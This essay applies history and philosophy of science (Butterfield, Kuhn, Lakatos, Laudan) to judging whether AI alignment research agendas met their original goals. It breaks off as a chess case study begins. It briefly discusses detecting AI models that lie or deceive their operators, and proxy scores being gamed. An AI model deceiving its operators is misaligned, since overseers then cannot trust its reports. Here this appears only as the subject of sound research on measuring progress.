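# Measuring alignment research progress against its original goals

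## Judging research by its original goal, and the problem of Whig history

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. In one branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of the computations inside it. In another, scalable oversight, they look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard or impossible for people to check, such as finding every flaw in a program of a million lines.

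Much of this work goes on within research agendas, which are lines of work with a stated problem, an approach, and a reason why success would help. Agendas often run for years and their goals change along the way, sometimes for good reasons, so anyone who later asks whether an agenda succeeded has to choose which version of the goal to judge it by. The obvious candidate is the original goal, meaning the one the founders stated in their first documents, before they knew any results.

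The choice matters more in alignment than in many other fields, where people can test their work directly. Engineers can load a bridge and see whether it holds. Alignment researchers mostly have no such test, because their final aim concerns systems more capable than any that now exist, in situations nobody has yet set up. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a satisfactory solution involves understanding whether AI systems adopt the intended objectives outside their training conditions and, where they do not, having a principled account of the failure. Misbehaviour by present systems is only partial evidence about this.

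*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) contrasts alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers would like to measure whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but that signal isn't available to them. They target proxies instead: behavioural tests, measurements of a model's internals, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials on weaker, safer models. Deciding what the results imply about alignment takes judgement, and reasonable experts can disagree.

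So the same people choose the goal, choose the measure, and report how well they have done. They may be honest, and often nobody else knows enough to do it, but this arrangement makes it easy for them to overrate their own progress. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a circular problem. Researchers could design a better benchmark if they could reliably measure the gap between a benchmark and the true objective, but they have no such measure, so they cannot tell how good their benchmarks are. The paper concludes that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives. That may be too strong, but even if it is right, people can often use documents and results to judge whether an agenda delivered what its founders said it would, without measuring alignment itself.

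*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives another reason to fix the target early, which is that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event. It proposes assessing alignment against intentions or other targets fixed in advance. Its model is negligence law, in which courts judge an action by what the person could have known at the time. The argument is about AI systems, but it applies almost unchanged to research groups, which can reinterpret what they were trying to do at least as easily as developers can. The legal comparison also helps researchers, because a bet can be sensible and still fail, so missing a goal does not in itself count against the people who set it.

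### From the ultimate aim to the proxy

Three levels connect what alignment researchers ultimately want to what they put in a results table. The top level is the ultimate aim. The middle level is the agenda goal, which is what one research agenda would contribute to that aim. The bottom level is the proxy, a measurable task or score that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly.

In an invented example, the ultimate aim is that advanced AI systems do not deceive the people who run them. The agenda goal is a method that detects, from a model's internal activity, when the model asserts something it represents as false. The proxy is the method's accuracy on 2,000 answers from a present-day model, half of which the model gave when instructed to lie.

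Suppose the accuracy is 95%. Connecting this result to the agenda goal requires assuming that lying under instruction looks the same inside the model as lying for the model's own reasons. Connecting the agenda goal to the ultimate aim requires assuming that the method still works on a much more capable model and that operators would act on its warnings. An accuracy of 95% is not evidence for any of these assumptions, and raising it to 98% would not change that. A crude experiment on uninstructed lies, with an accuracy of 70%, might well be worth more than that improvement, because it would give evidence about the first assumption.

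*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats this gap as the alignment problem, which it defines as the distance between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. It proposes that developers train models using a family of proxies, each with its own data and threshold of acceptable loss, instead of putting the whole objective into one loss function (the number that training reduces). The model learns from some of the proxies, and developers check whether its success extends to the others. Preset thresholds and held-out tests are also useful for judging research. Setting a threshold beforehand fixes what will count as success, and a good result on a test is better evidence if researchers were not working towards that test.

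It is better evidence because of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. At least two mechanisms cause this, and only one of them requires people to change their behavior.

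Selection alone is enough to cause trouble. Let a method's score P be the sum of its real merit G and some unrelated component N, such as luck or quirks of the test set. Let G and N be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean zero. Then the expected merit of a method with score p is

E[G | P = p] = p × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)).

If merit and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, a method that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the typical method. A field that picks its winners by score will therefore overestimate their advantage by a factor of two, even if no one does anything wrong.

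The problem gets worse once people try to raise the score, because the easiest ways of raising it may increase N and leave G unchanged. In the lie-detection case, a researcher might keep whichever variant of the method scores best, without noticing that the model's instructed lies are shorter than its honest answers and that the chosen variant partly measures length. The correlation between score and merit that justified the proxy was observed when nobody was aiming at the score, so it may not hold once people are.

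*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines proxy–target divergence as a case where scores on the proxy rise but a separate measurement of the target shows no gain, a loss, or an unclear result. Detecting it therefore requires both measurements. The target measurement is usually missing for the ultimate aim of alignment, but researchers can often get at least a rough one for an agenda's goal, for example by looking for uninstructed lies. This is the practical reason to judge agendas at the middle level of the chain.

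### Five things that can happen to a goal

Over the years researchers may do any of five things to an agenda goal. The lie-detection case will serve for all of them.

1. They narrow it. The method was going to work on language models in general, and now it is going to work on factual statements by one family of models. The problem is of the same kind and smaller. Most good science involves some of this.
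2. They replace it with a proxy. Accuracy on the 2,000 answers began as evidence for something else. Some years later, papers open by presenting that accuracy as the problem, and nobody argues any more for the link between the two.
3. They redefine it through its key word. In the founding document "deception" meant asserting what the model represents as false. In later papers it covers any false answer, including honest mistakes. "We can detect deception" remains available as a sentence throughout, and it has come to describe a different achievement.
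4. They postpone it. The goal stands, but the date moves, or a preliminary stage appears in front of it. Honest projects run late all the time, so one postponement tells an observer little. If the date moves whenever it comes near, no result can ever count against the agenda.
5. They drop it.

These categories can overlap. If researchers narrow a goal until only the benchmark remains, they have also replaced it with a proxy, and it is fine to record both.

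Any of these changes can be declared or silent. In a declared change, the researchers announce the new goal and explain why they changed it, preferably where readers of the old claim will see it. In a silent change they do neither, though they may not be hiding anything. For example, a new doctoral student might read the group's last three papers, assume that the benchmark in them is the problem to solve, and write a fourth paper on it, without anyone having decided to abandon the original goal. A declared change can still be a bad one, since the reasons given may be bad.

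Silent dropping is the hardest to detect because later papers don't mention the goal at all, while a narrowed or redefined goal leaves traces in them. A reader who works backwards from the newest paper, looking for the origins of the group's current work, will miss the dropped goal.

### Reading history backwards

Historians call this way of reading Whig history. The Whigs were an English political party, and Whig historians described the country's past as the advance of parliamentary government and liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Herbert Butterfield (1931) extended the label to any history written "with one eye, so to speak, upon the present".

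Butterfield objected partly to how historians select their material. A historian who looks for the present in the past sorts people into those who furthered progress and those who obstructed it, keeps whatever resembles today, and leaves out the rest. The resulting history seems to show progress converging on the present, but that pattern comes from the historian's choice of what to include.

Butterfield also objected to mistaking outcomes for original purposes, and this objection matters most for research agendas. Whig historians often credited Martin Luther and the Protestants with religious liberty. On Butterfield's account, sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics each wanted their own religion to be the exclusive basis of society. Liberty grew very indirectly out of the clash between them and the unwelcome fact that both survived. Crediting it to the Protestants treats an outcome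 as an achieved aim, when outcomes are more often "a purpose that has been marred". A research group makes the same mistake if it set out to achieve A, ended up with B, and now describes B as its goal from the beginning.

A historian can avoid Whig history and still believe in progress. Nick Jardine, in *Whigs and Stories* (2003), notes that Butterfield never doubted that science and technology advance. Jack Haughton, in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'* (2025), argues that Butterfield's book contains its own theory of progress, in which it emerges from the interaction of opposing parties and wholly satisfies none of them. Likewise, a researcher can say that alignment has advanced a great deal, but risks writing Whig history when making claims about who was aiming at what.

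In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argues that scientists are especially prone to such claims. Textbooks mention only those parts of older work that look like contributions to today's problems, so earlier scientists seem to have been working on those problems all along. One of Kuhn's examples is John Dalton, famous for the atomic theory in chemistry. Dalton left three accounts of how he arrived at the theory. They contradict one another, but in all three he appears to have been interested from early on in the proportions in which elements combine. Kuhn writes that Dalton actually started as a meteorologist who wanted to know how water absorbs gases and how the atmosphere absorbs water, and that the chemical problems seem to have occurred to him only together with their solutions. Dalton need not have been lying, since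 founders who know how their work turned out may misremember how it began.

Kuhn notes that textbook authors credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element, although Boyle presented it as a paraphrase of a traditional idea and gave it in order to argue that elements do not exist. The wording of the definition changed little from Aristotle through Boyle and Lavoisier to modern textbooks, but its meaning shifted with the theories and laboratory procedures around it.

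To avoid Whig history, Kuhn argued in a 1968 article that historians should, as far as possible, set aside the science they know, learn the subject from the textbooks and journals of the period, and ask what a past scientist "thought he had discovered" and on what basis. Someone judging a research agenda this way would read its founding documents as a colleague would have read them in the month they appeared.

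Adrian Wilson (2017) corrects Kuhn's picture in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, arguing that scientists exaggerate breaks with the past as readily as they hide them. Lavoisier proclaimed his own revolution in chemistry, and "classical" physics did not exist as a category until Max Planck defined it to contrast with his own claims. An assessor should therefore be as wary of "this is an entirely new paradigm" as of "this is what we always meant", because either claim can release a group from an old promise.

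### How much of the present to let in

Hasok Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, argues against the anti-Whig tradition that some presentism is unavoidable. Historians live in the present, pick their subjects by present concerns, and have to explain themselves to present readers. A historian who managed to think like Aristotle would need a second historian to interpret the result. Historians can still choose which parts of the present to set aside, and that choice depends on what the history is for.

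Chang therefore separates three ideas that people often conflate. Presentism is writing history from present purposes and perspectives, and it has many varieties. Whiggism is the variety in which the historian assumes progress and considers present science unequivocally better than past science. Triumphalism is the cruder practice of siding with whoever won.

Chang's example is a plaque on a chapel in Leeds that calls Joseph Priestley, minister there from 1767 to 1773, the "discoverer of oxygen". Priestley would have denied this, because he believed he had found "dephlogisticated air", a notion from the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier would have denied it too, since he claimed the discovery for himself. The wording is whiggish because it describes Priestley's gas in the vocabulary of the side that won. Chang still finds it useful, because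 the triumphalist story gives Lavoisier all the credit, and the plaque reminds people that a stubborn believer in phlogiston made the gas and told Lavoisier about it.

Measuring agendas against their original goals is presentist in Chang's sense, but harmlessly so, because people ask in order to decide what to fund and rely on now. Answering also requires present knowledge. Jardine observes that historians would be paralysed if they could use no knowledge that the historical actors lacked, and could not even diagnose a dead person's illness. Likewise, an assessor may need an experiment from last month to show that a method from six years ago never worked. A sensible approach is to take the goal as it was stated at the time and use the best evidence available today to judge whether anyone reached it.

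The physicist Steven Weinberg, who defended whig history of science in The New York Review of Books, raises a harder objection. The historian David Lindberg had written that a scientific theory should be judged by its success with the problems of its own day. Weinberg calls this nonsense, because science aims to understand the world and progresses partly by learning which questions to ask. The Greeks asked "What is the world made of?" too early, but it was a good question, while "What is the natural place of fire?" was a bad one. If an agenda's original goal was to answer a bad question, then whether it met that goal is a poor measure of its success.

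Weinberg is right that reaching the original goal and producing something valuable are different achievements. According to Wilson, who follows the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, Gregor Mendel studied hybrids as an alternative to evolution for explaining species. In 1900 William Bateson and others took up his results as a mechanism of inheritance that would support evolution. Mendel's work looks like a modest contribution if judged by his own goal, though its later use makes it among the most important in biology. A record of research progress should include both judgments and keep them separate.

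However, the objection is a much weaker reason for letting present researchers restate old goals in alignment than it is in astronomy. Weinberg's case depends on our now being confident that Copernicus was right. Nobody can yet be that confident about which alignment agendas were on the right track, so the field's current opinion is a poor standard for correcting its earlier aims. If researchers come to think that their founding question was a bad one, they can publish that as a finding, with the evidence, and so declare the change of goal.

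### Recovering an original goal

The most basic rule for establishing an original goal is to use documents dated from the time, such as the founding paper, the grant application, or the launch announcement as first published. People edit web pages, so an archived copy is better than the live one. Retrospectives and interviews are good evidence of how a goal changed but weak evidence of what it was, as Dalton's three accounts show. The same caution applies to the introductions of later papers, since Wilson counts the ordinary literature review among the places where scientists construct an imagined past. A preregistration is about the best record available, because researchers publish their question, measure and analysis before they have results.

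A second rule is to separate one author's hope from a group's commitment. If five people sign a founding paper that proposes to study some problem, and one of them says in an interview that the work might solve alignment, the remark is evidence about that person but doesn't commit the other four. Butterfield similarly warns that finding the first man who talked about religious liberty is not the same as finding its origin. It helps to note who made each statement, where, and whether it came with a date, a budget or a criterion of success.

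An assessor should also copy out the original sentence and find out what its important terms meant to its authors at the time, because a paraphrase in current vocabulary can introduce the kind of redefinition the assessment is meant to detect. Jardine reports that by the 1970s and 1980s, historians of science who worried about Whiggishness were mainly worried about describing past work in categories its authors did not have, as when people speak of Aristotle's "biology". Jardine thinks the harmful kind of anachronism is rare among professional historians today, but the history of alignment comes largely from people who took part in it, and they have less distance and more at stake.

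The rule that takes the most self-restraint is to record vagueness instead of repairing it. Some founding documents never say what would count as success. If assessors fill in the missing criterion, a friendly one will choose something achievable and a hostile one something impossible, and either way the agenda is judged against a goal that the assessor made up. It is better to write "no criterion stated", set out the plausible readings, and show how the verdict depends on them. Vagueness may be innocent, particularly at the start of a field, when people lack the concepts to be more exact. Even so, a group that never said what success would look like cannot later claim the credit due to one that did.

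These rules protect researchers from their critics as well as critics from researchers. Ernst Mayr (1990), in *When is Historiography Whiggish?*, observes that the winners of a scientific controversy almost invariably misrepresent the losers afterwards. He also objects to critics who blame Lamarck for believing in the inheritance of acquired characters, which nobody seriously challenged until 1883. Critics of alignment research make a similar error when they give an agenda a bolder goal than it stated. For example, a critic might summarize "We hope to make progress on detecting deception" as a promise to detect deception, and then say the promise was broken. A critic might also skip a level of the chain and judge the agenda by the ultimate aim, a test that every agenda in the field would fail. Critics who say that researchers broke a promise should be able to quote it.

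## Lakatos's criteria, and when changing the problem is legitimate

After finding that an agenda's researchers now pursue a different goal from the original one, an evaluator still has to decide whether the change was a good idea. The best-known criteria for this come from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who taught at the London School of Economics. Lakatos wanted to distinguish scientists who sensibly stick with an idea in trouble from those who merely protect it. These criteria are about a research programme's predictions. He had an earlier, less familiar idea about what happens to the problem a programme is working on, and it fits alignment better.

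### Hard core, protective belt and new predictions

Lakatos was reacting to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say in advance which observation would make them give it up. Scientists don't treat their best theories this way. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), a radio talk, Lakatos points out that when Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and Lakatos thought they were right to.

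Lakatos argues that we should judge research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a hard core. The hard core of Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Astronomers can't predict what will be in the sky tonight from these laws alone. They also need auxiliary hypotheses about the masses and positions of the planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere, and any undiscovered bodies. If the hard core H and the auxiliary hypotheses A together imply an observation O, and O doesn't happen, it follows only that H and A are not both true. Researchers can keep H and change A, which is why Lakatos calls the auxiliary hypotheses a protective belt.

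A programme also comes with hints about how to change the belt. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers knew to look for another body pulling on it. Astronomers did this for Uranus and found Neptune in 1846. They did the same for Mercury and spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. They adjusted the belt in the same way both times, so a willingness to adjust it cannot distinguish bad science from good.

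Lakatos looked instead at what the adjustments yield. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if it makes both theoretical progress, meaning that each new theory predicts something that its predecessor, its rivals and common knowledge did not, and empirical progress, meaning that some of those predictions come true. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) adds that a programme also degenerates if its new predictions come from patches unrelated to its guiding ideas.

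Lakatos's favorite example was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to conclude that a comet seen in 1682 moved in a long ellipse and would return around 1758. Most people at the time took comets for warnings from an angry God, and a lesser-known theory of Kepler's held that they travelled in straight lines and would never return. The comet reappeared at Christmas 1758, after both Newton and Halley had died.

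Halley gave a rough date for the comet's return after noticing that its 1682 orbit closely matched those of comets seen in 1531 and 1607. Lakatos wrongly says that he calculated the return to the minute after watching a brief stretch of the comet's path. In 1758, Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues made a more precise prediction by calculating how far the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet. They put its closest approach to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it came on 13 March, at the edge of their margin. This history supports Lakatos's argument better than his own version does, because Clairaut's team improved the protective belt, sharpened the prediction and stated the margin of error before anyone had seen the comet return.

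Mercury's orbit exposed a problem with Lakatos's original definition of a new prediction. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the shift, and physicists generally count this as strong evidence for the theory. But astronomers had known about the shift for decades, so under Lakatos's rule, explaining it did not count in the theory's favor. Lakatos accepted an amendment proposed by his collaborator Elie Zahar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a known fact also counts as new if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the hard core to explain it.

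Machine learning researchers follow the same reasoning when they test a model on data they kept out of its training. The drawback of Zahar's amendment is that the verdict now depends on what people were trying to do. Einstein wrote to Conrad Habicht in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit. He was therefore thinking about the orbit years before he had the theory, and it takes some historical work to say how far it shaped the equations. Anyone who applies the amendment needs dated documents, for much the same reason as someone trying to recover an original goal.

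### Drifting away from the problem

Most alignment agendas are attempts to solve a problem, and only some offer a theory that predicts new facts, so Lakatos's earlier idea suits them better. In *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978, first published in 1968), he observes that a successful programme always has dozens of puzzles to work on, some of which it created. Researchers get absorbed in these puzzles and stop asking how far they have solved the original problem, or what they gave up along the way. They can travel away from that problem "with enormous speed" without noticing.

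Lakatos calls the replacement of one problem by another a problem-shift. It is progressive if the new problem is more interesting than the original and degenerating if it is less interesting. In the extreme case, researchers end up working only on problems they created while trying to solve the first one. His modest remedy is to stop solving problems now and then, review the original problem, and assess the shift.

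Lakatos developed the idea for a dispute about Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who spent much of his later career on inductive logic. Deductive logic settles whether a conclusion follows from its premises, while inductive logic was supposed to give a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Popper, who thought that evidence can refute theories but never confirm them, attacked the project for years and, by the usual professional standards, lost. The philosopher John Fox, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the common view that Popper's refutations all failed and that Carnap earned an A+. Lakatos accepted this but argued that Carnap's programme had still gone wrong.

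As Lakatos tells it, Carnap started with the exciting question of how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. To answer it, he needed a formal language for stating theories and evidence, a rule for assigning probabilities to its sentences, and grounds for choosing that rule among infinitely many. Each of these hard problems produced more. Carnap and his colleagues solved some of them, so the programme looked busy and successful to the people in it, but they ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

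A small calculation shows how theories dropped out. Suppose that every ball is either white or not, and that the first n balls drawn are all white. Under the rule that Carnap favoured in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the probability that the next m balls are all white is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 white balls, the probability that the next ball is white is about 0.999. The probability that the next million are all white is only about 0.001, and it approaches zero as the number of future balls grows without limit. A law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, so on this rule no finite amount of evidence can give it a probability above zero.

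Carnap openly acknowledged this. He proposed measuring the probability that the next instance will obey the law, and argued that this is what people need. An engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold for the bridges they build, not for every bridge in an infinite universe. Carnap declared the change and gave a decent reason for it, but the question about theories remained unanswered, and Lakatos thought that was the interesting question.

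Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, argues that Lakatos got Carnap's original goal wrong. On Lakatos's reading, Carnap set out to find true principles for judging whether scientific beliefs are rational, and had to settle for a calculus of coherent beliefs. Groves replies that Carnap had wanted a calculus all along, and cites his early statements. In 1950 Carnap described his system as a corrected reconstruction of the inductive thinking that people already do, and in 1953 he compared his task to that of Aristotle, who didn't invent deduction either. Groves suspects that Lakatos assumed Carnap shared his own strong concern with telling science from pseudoscience.

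Groves reports that Carnap saw only a draft of the essay without the main argument, and asked Lakatos, who was editing the conference volume, to leave it out. Lakatos printed it with no reply from Carnap.

*2Turns in Induction* (2015) is harsher about the logic itself, holding that Carnap's system fails to capture how induction works in science. This is compatible with Groves's defence, because the system can fail at something Carnap never set out to do. Judging by the quotations Groves gives, the charge that Carnap abandoned his goal looks weak. Lakatos's opinion that a different problem would have been more valuable still stands. The concept of a degenerating problem-shift is still a good one, but Lakatos seems to have misapplied it the first time he used it, by assigning Carnap a goal that was not his own.

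Lakatos's condition for a good shift was that the new problem be more interesting or important than the old one, which allows for lucky accidents. A teacher in one of his dialogues remarks that Columbus "did not reach India but he discovered something quite interesting." It is unclear who should judge this, because people who have spent five years on a new problem will tend to find it interesting, or they would have left. This may do little harm in pure mathematics, but an alignment agenda has a purpose outside itself, so the condition can be stricter there. A solution to the new problem should contribute more to the ultimate aim than a solution to the old one would. Researchers need more than enthusiasm to show this, and outsiders can check their argument.

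### Monster-barring

The Columbus remark comes from *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), a dialogue in which a class discusses a conjecture about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof, and a student produces a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

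Another student answers that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and tightens the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The problem is that it can dismiss any counterexample, so anyone who keeps doing it ends up claiming only that V − E + F = 2 for all solids for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos later lists monster-barring among the ad hoc moves that add no content.

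Changing a definition after a counterexample can also be good mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the class restricts the conjecture to "normal" polyhedra, without holes or tunnels. This rules out a counterexample shaped like a picture frame, but it also rules out a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces and satisfies the formula. That leaves the question of how the three numbers are related in solids of every kind. Mathematicians who worked on that question learned how tunnels and the shapes of faces affect the count. They based their new definitions on why the proof had failed, and those definitions led to results about the awkward solids as well as the well-behaved ones.

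The same distinction applies to the hypothetical lie detector from the previous section. Suppose it misses a false statement, and its designers reply that the model held no stable belief on the matter, so the statement wasn't really deception. They might be right, and they have learned something if they can identify unstable beliefs by an independent measurement and use it to predict which other statements the detector will miss. But if their only evidence of an unstable belief is that the detector missed the statement, they have merely redefined deception to exclude a counterexample, which Lakatos called monster-barring.

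### A rule with no time limit

Lakatos warned that young programmes may need decades to produce anything, and that degenerating ones can recover. His friend and opponent Paul Feyerabend, who wrote *Against Method* (1975), asked what use the criteria then had. Lakatos set no time limit, and without one the criteria have no practical force, because a programme that is doing badly may be at the start of a long advance.

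The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If funders and scientists act on the criteria by abandoning degenerating programmes, they will sometimes end one that was about to recover. Lakatos would then be ruling out good science, as he accused Popper of doing. If nobody acts on the criteria, they rule nothing out, and his position is hard to distinguish from Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes".

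Lakatos replied that his critics had confused appraisal with advice. He thought researchers could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not "deny its poor public record" or deceive themselves about the risk of staying.

That answer would be consistent if he had stopped there. But in the next paragraph he says that journal editors should refuse to publish the adherents' papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them, which would leave them to carry on mostly in private. This is strong advice, and it puts him back on the first horn. He did concede that such decisions take common sense and should be open to appeal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he spent six years of letters to Feyerabend threatening to demolish the argument but never produced a counterargument, and the problem is still open.

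His honesty requirement withstands the dilemma better than the rest because it needs no time limit and doesn't require anyone to stop work. A funder, or a student choosing a thesis topic, can look at the record and decide whether the risk is worth taking. But somebody has to keep the record, and the adherents have the least reason to want it kept.

Researchers can also set the time limit that Lakatos could not. He thought it unreasonable for Popper to demand that scientists say in advance which observation would make them give up a theory, since no Newtonian could have done so. But a group can say what it expects to have working in three years without staking its whole hard core on the prediction. If the prediction fails, the group can carry on, with the failure on its record.

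### Lakatos as a Whig historian

Lakatos's way of writing history is a bad guide to what a programme's founders intended. He gave what he called a rational reconstruction, an account of how the ideas ought to have developed, and used footnotes to record what people had really done. For example, the chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Lakatos says the "Proutian programme" included a plan to overthrow the theories used to measure atomic weights. Prout never stated such a plan, as Lakatos admits when he writes that "the Proutian programme is not Prout's programme". Lakatos also includes electron spin in Niels Bohr's programme of 1913 because it fits the outline so naturally, although Bohr may not have thought of it.

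Kuhn objected that no historian would knowingly include a false factual report in a narrative. In *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, Dimitrakos identifies radical anti-presentism as one of the tenets behind this criticism. Lakatos answered that all history depends on some theory about what matters, and that he had used footnotes to tell readers where his account departed from events. *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered* concludes that historians need both an account of the ideas and an account of the people.

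The defence works for judging whether whole-number atomic weights were a fruitful idea, since that doesn't depend on what Prout had in mind, but not for judging whether a group reached its original goal. A historian who adds later discoveries to the founders' plan can make almost any programme look like a success, which is the Whig error described in the previous section. So Lakatos's criteria are worth using, but an assessor should apply them to what the founders wrote.

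### Verdicts that did not last

Some judgments by Lakatos's followers look poor now. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the environmentalist programme in IQ research was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Environmentalists explained differences between groups' average scores by upbringing and circumstances, and hereditarians explained them by genes. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of massive gains in average scores between generations in fourteen nations. Genes could not explain those gains, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flynn's discovery put the supposedly degenerate programme ahead.

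Artificial intelligence has a comparable history. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simple one-layer neural networks then popular cannot compute certain elementary functions. For years afterwards, most of the field's effort went into symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Lakatos's term and called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, because methods that had succeeded in narrow domains kept failing when researchers extended them to everyday common sense.

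Dreyfus's verdict has held up well, since the leading AI systems today are neural networks. Their success overturned the older verdict against networks, though even Dreyfus had doubts about them. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart warned that networks might also have a very long way to go if intelligence takes a whole organism living in a culture. Networks came back partly by winning contests that other researchers had designed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, where it had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

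These stories show that a programme can recover, but not how often this happens. People tell them because they are surprising, and nobody keeps a list of the programmes that degenerated and stayed that way. Every verdict should therefore state the date it applies to. After Flynn's discovery, a critic could still have been right that the environmentalists had predicted little that was new by 1974, but not that their programme was finished.

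### When aims can rationally change

Lakatos says that a new problem may be better than the old one, but he says little about how people can argue over what to aim at. Popper, in a passage that Lakatos quotes, wrote that the choice of a purpose "goes beyond rational argument". Larry Laudan disagreed. He argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that aims, methods and theories constrain one another, so what scientists learn about the world can give them reason to drop an aim.

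Laudan offers two main grounds for changing an aim. The first is that the aim is utopian, meaning that there is good reason to think nobody can reach it, that it is too vague for anyone to say what reaching it would mean, or that it is clear but nobody could ever tell whether they had reached it. The second is that the aim scientists profess conflicts with the work they admire. Many eighteenth-century followers of Newton said that science must avoid hypotheses about unobservable things, yet they accepted theories full of invisible fluids. Scientists eventually changed the professed aim to fit the practice.

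Scientists once sought to prove their theories from facts. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos recalls that the physicist André-Marie Ampère claimed in a book's title to have deduced his theory of electrodynamics "unequivocally" from experiment, but mentioned at the end that he had never performed some of the experiments. After Einstein displaced Newton, scientists largely gave up this goal. Hardly anyone calls that evasive, because scientists had learned that no method could deliver such proof.

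A replacement aim has to pass the same tests. It must be reachable as far as anyone knows, clear enough to recognize, and consistent with what the researchers do. If several aims pass, Laudan accepts that reasonable people can go on disagreeing. He also accepts that every claim of progress is relative to some set of aims, so anyone claiming progress should say which aims they are using.

For alignment, Laudan's grounds for dropping an aim are too permissive on their own. The previous section mentioned an argument that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives. If that is right, researchers may be unable to tell whether they have reached the ultimate aim, and Laudan would let them drop it. Scientists lost little when they gave up on certainty, because physics works well without it. But if researchers find that they cannot make a certain kind of AI system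 safe, or cannot tell whether they have, the danger remains, and anyone planning to build the system on the assumption that it would be safe needs to know. Researchers who drop a safety goal as unreachable should therefore announce the change as prominently as they made the original promise.

### From theories to safety

A theory that correctly predicts a bridge's collapse earns credit under Lakatos's criteria, even if nobody can prevent the collapse. Similarly, an alignment researcher might be the first to predict correctly that some training method will produce deceptive models. That would be real progress in understanding, but it wouldn't show whether anyone can prevent the deception. Practical ability can also come before understanding. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. An assessor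 therefore needs to report separately what an agenda's researchers have learned and what they can now do.

Lakatos's idea of novelty also applies to the second account if we consider successes instead of predictions. On Zahar's version, a success counts for more if the method works on cases it was not built for. On Lakatos's original version, it counts for more if no rival or simpler method can already do the same. A lie detector built from lies a model was told to tell would meet Zahar's condition if it also caught lies the model told without instruction. It would meet Lakatos's condition only if it caught lies that, for example, a person reading the transcript would miss.

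Lakatos's patience suits alignment research less well. Astronomers left Mercury's odd orbit unexplained for over fifty years without harming anyone. An unexplained failure in a safety method is more pressing because people may be relying on the method in the meantime. Alignment research also has a deadline of the kind that Feyerabend said was missing. An agenda meant to make a certain generation of AI systems safe has missed its goal if its results arrive after companies have deployed those systems, even if it remains promising as science.

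Four questions follow for each of the cases below:

1. Which problem are the researchers working on now, and would anyone outside the agenda need it solved?
2. If the goal changed, or the meaning of its key word did, did the researchers say so, and did they show that the old goal was unreachable or that the new one would contribute more to the ultimate aim?
3. What can they now do in cases they did not design their methods for, and that simpler or rival methods cannot?
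4. Which of their failures have they put on the public record?

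## Computer chess: from understanding thought to winning games

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Researchers had been working towards this for almost fifty years. Some of those who started the work had hoped to find out how thinking works, but few observers believed Deep Blue had revealed much about that.

### What the founders wanted

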